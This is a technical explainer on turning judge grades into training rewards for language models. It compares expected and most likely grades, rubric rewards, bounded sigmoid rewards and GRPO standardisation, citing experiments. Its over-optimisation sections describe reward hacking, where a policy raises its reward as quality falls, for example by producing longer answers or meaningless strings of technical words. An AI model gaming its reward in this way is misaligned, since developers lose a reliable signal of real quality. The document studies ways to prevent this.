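Every read-out based on grade values has a ceiling. With the thresholds from the earlier worked example (−2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2), latent scores of 1, 4 and 7 give expected grades of about 3.66, 4.84 and 4.99. If β = 1, a policy trained on latent scores multiplies the odds by 20 for the improvement from 1 to 4 and again for the improvement from 4 to 7. A policy trained on expected grades multiplies them by 3.2 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so training only weakly favors the second.

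Near the bottom of the scale, scores of −4 and −7 give expected grades of 1.16 and 1.01, so a policy loses very little reward by going from a bad response to a far worse one. Lowering the value assigned to a grade of 1 would reduce both rewards but still leave them close together.

The latent score avoids this compression, but grades provide too little information to check it far beyond the outer thresholds. If a response has a score of 7, a hundred people will all give it a 5 about 51% of the time. With a score of 10, they will do so 97% of the time. A hundred 5s are therefore compatible with either score, yet the latent reward favours a response with the higher score by a factor of 20. Far beyond the thresholds, the model has to extrapolate from features such as length. If longer answers earned better grades in the training data, the score may keep rising with length after people have stopped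 seeing any improvement.

A developer could cap the latent score near 5, where the model predicts that 95% of people will give the top grade, and leave the bottom uncapped so that very bad responses still receive lower rewards than bad ones. The developer would still need evidence from outside the grades to decide how low those scores should go.

### Expected grades and most likely grades

Most experiments on read-outs use language models as judges. Usually only the judge's most likely grade is used, which discards the rest of its predicted distribution. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested alternatives with four judges on two benchmarks. The average of the distribution was more accurate than the most likely judgement in 92 of 120 cases. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for two judges that graded each response from 1 to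 9 without first writing out their reasoning. A tie counts as half right.

| Read-out | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade | 84.0 | 72.2 |
| Median grade | 84.6 | 73.6 |
| First percentile | 84.3 | 76.0 |
| Expected grade | 88.0 | 79.3 |
| Independent draws | 87.8 | 78.9 |
| Risk-averse expected grade | 88.4 | 79.9 |

The expected grade is more accurate than the most likely grade mainly because it breaks ties. GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs, and the expected grade picked the better response in 72% of these. That adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 points, to the accuracy, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that using the most likely grade instead lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, and also attributes the drop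 to ties. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's most likely grade still tied in 20% of pairs even on a scale from 1 to 99.

Written reasoning narrowed the distributions, so the expected grade had less advantage over the most likely grade. On RewardBench, leaving out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the expected grade and 1.4 points with the most likely grade.

The risk-averse read-out subtracts a measure of how far grades tend to fall below their average. It would rank A above B, with scores of 2.79 and 2.10. The expected grade is the same for both, and independent draws favour B. However, the three methods score within about a point of each other on RewardBench. Pairs like A and B are probably rare there, so the benchmark helps little in choosing between these read-outs.

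Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that expected grades usually agree better with human ratings than the most likely grades do. They tried scales with top grades of 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100 in 30 combinations of judge and data set, and each scale was the best in at least one. Choosing the scale on validation data worked better than always using 5 or 10 grades.

### Training on judges' grades

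Expected grades also seem to help in policy training, but the evidence is less clear. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical questions, using two judges with a written list of criteria for each question. They combined the judges' expected grades, giving less weight to a judge whose distribution was more spread out. If the judges differed by more than about 1.2 grades on a five-grade scale, the researchers neutralised the response by giving it the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

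With this filter, training with expected grades gave a score of 0.364 on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Training with whole-number grades gave 0.295. However, the two setups also differed in how much weight each judge received, and according to the paper's description, the whole-number grades used a ten-grade scale instead of a five-grade one. Without the filter, training with expected grades gave 0.330, slightly below training with either judge alone (0.338 and 0.339).

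The score depended heavily on how the judges were weighted. On a subset of HealthBench, weighting each judge by the probability of its most likely grade, without changing the expected grades, lowered the score from 0.336 to 0.214. Scores may also vary considerably between training runs. With another pair of judges, a slightly looser filter lowered the score from 0.330 to 0.273, although it changed the treatment of only about 3% of responses. The gain of 0.069 is therefore weak evidence about the read-out itself.

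Liu and colleagues warn that the filter can discard a response when only one judge has noticed a safety problem.

### Single grades and checklists

A rubric replaces a general judgement of quality with a list of criteria written for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics with ordinary grades by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Their baseline reward was a judge's grade from 1 to 10. In one rubric version, the judge decided whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was a weighted share of the criteria met. In another, the judge read the criteria and gave a single grade from 1 to 10.

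The single grade with a rubric worked best overall. It beat the ordinary grade by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. So the improvement came from giving the judge better information about what to look for, not from abandoning grades.

A further experiment with HealthBench prompts shows how much that information mattered:

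| What the judge saw besides the response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone produced about two thirds of the largest gain. All five methods used a 1-to-10 grade, so this result suggests that better instructions for graders can matter more than the read-out.

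In the version with a weighted share, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. A response that misses an essential criterion can make up for it by meeting four optional ones. Like values for grades, these weights make a trade-off explicit, but the researchers chose them without asking people about such trade-offs. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

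Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum of points with a latent score based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In the theory's two-parameter model, a response with quality s meets criterion j with probability σ(a_j(s − b_j)), where b_j is the criterion's difficulty and a_j measures how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. Meeting a criterion with a large a_j is stronger evidence of quality, so it raises the score more.

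Their method averaged 1.7 points more than standard training with summed points across four sets of tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points more on hard medical and scientific criteria. But the weights measure how informative each criterion is about a shared quality, not how important it is. A warning about a dangerous drug combination might have little to do with the other criteria, and would then receive a low weight even if leaving it out could kill someone.

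### Bounded rewards and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation happens when a policy keeps raising its reward after its responses have stopped improving. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested whether a bounded reward prevents this. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. Their preferred reward is

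σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward model's score for a response from the policy before this training. This is the Bradley–Terry probability of beating that reference response. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises fastest when the two responses are equally good.

| Reward used for training | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
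| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Logarithm of σ, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0 and are adjusted for length. Training on the raw score ruined the policy, which sometimes produced meaningless strings of technical words. The clipped score also failed, so a bound alone was not enough. Its limits move with the running average, so the policy could probably keep increasing its reward by pushing the average up.

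The sigmoid also shrinks differences between scores at least fourfold, because its slope is never more than ¼. With the same KL coefficient, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy therefore becomes at least four times as strong relative to the reward. This could explain part of the benefit, because Fu and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty on raw scores also improved the win rate. Their tests with a cap are better evidence that the bound itself helps, because a cap leaves scores below it unchanged, and lower caps reduced over-optimisation.

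The main test also favours their method, because it measures the win rate against the starting model, and the reward estimates the chance of beating that same model. The MT-Bench scores, which rate each answer from 0 to 10, still support the same conclusion.

Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's predicted preference rates with win rates from an independent judge during training. The two agreed at first, but less closely once the predicted rate rose above about 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.4. Training pushes the policy toward responses with unusually high scores, so a reward model calibrated on ordinary pairs may not stay calibrated, and refitting the curve on old data would not solve this.

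The benefit depended on the model and the training method. With PPO on another data set, raw scores led to over-optimisation in three models, two of which collapsed. A fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved steadily with either reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves the best result a policy reaches during training. Its main benefit is that performance stays high for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training.

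An expected grade is bounded too, but the thresholds fix where it is steepest. If the policy already gets mostly 5s, its rewards start on the flat part of the curve. Fu and colleagues found that sigmoids worked worse when they were not centred on the starting policy, which suggests that a developer in this position should collect grades on a more demanding scale.

### Rewards standardised within a group

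Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method in the rubric experiments, has no critic. It samples several responses to each prompt and converts their rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each response:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Adding the same number to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. Correcting for one person's severity and stretching, such as Raj's, would therefore make no difference if the same correction applied to the whole group. The relative gaps between rewards within a group can still matter. If three responses have latent scores of 1, 4 and 7, using those scores as rewards gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Using their expected grades gives −1.41, 0.57 and 0.83, so the ceiling on grades still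 removes much of the difference between the two best responses.

With only two responses per group, even this information disappears, because the advantages are always −1 and 1 unless the rewards are equal. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example with three equally likely responses and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The average reward is 1.33, so ordinary training would lower the score that the policy assigns to the middle response. With standardised groups of two, the middle response has the higher reward when paired with one of the other responses and the lower reward when paired with the other. Its score therefore does not change on average, and the same would be true with rewards of 0, 1 and 100.

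Standardising also magnifies small differences. If two responses have expected grades of 4.84 and two have 4.99, their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as if the grades had been 1 and 5. This restores the training signal when grades are close to the maximum, but if the difference of 0.15 is only an error in the reward model, the policy is trained on that error as strongly as on a real difference.

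*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses this problem for recommendation systems, where a reward can be the share of people who named an item. If one person in 40 named an item and nobody named the others in its group, the item gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. In one run without a control on output length, training with averaged rewards became unstable, and the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally with such a control, so the researchers treat the amplification as a worst case.

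Rewards of 0 and 1 behave differently. Suppose a developer rewards every response graded 3 or better and wants medical prompts to count twice as much. Doubling the reward on those prompts would have no effect, because the factor cancels. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves this for any positive factor that depends only on the prompt. It adds that transformations of continuous rewards generally still have some effect, since they can change the relative gaps within a group.

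Standardising may also explain why Fu and colleagues' bounded reward helped less with GRPO. They suggest that the sigmoid helps in important part by making the critic more stable, and GRPO has no critic. But standardising also limits extreme rewards. In a group of five, no advantage can exceed 2, however large the raw reward. This limit did not fully prevent over-optimisation. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 under raw rewards, and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid.

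A developer who wants the size of the gaps between grades to matter can subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the key change in the Dr. GRPO variant. A prompt whose responses differ by four grades then has more influence than one whose responses differ by 0.15, but the developer again has to justify the spacing of the grades. The developer can also divide by a standard deviation for the whole batch. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, this kept training with averaged rewards stable, although scaling by group gave better results for a 2-billion-parameter model.
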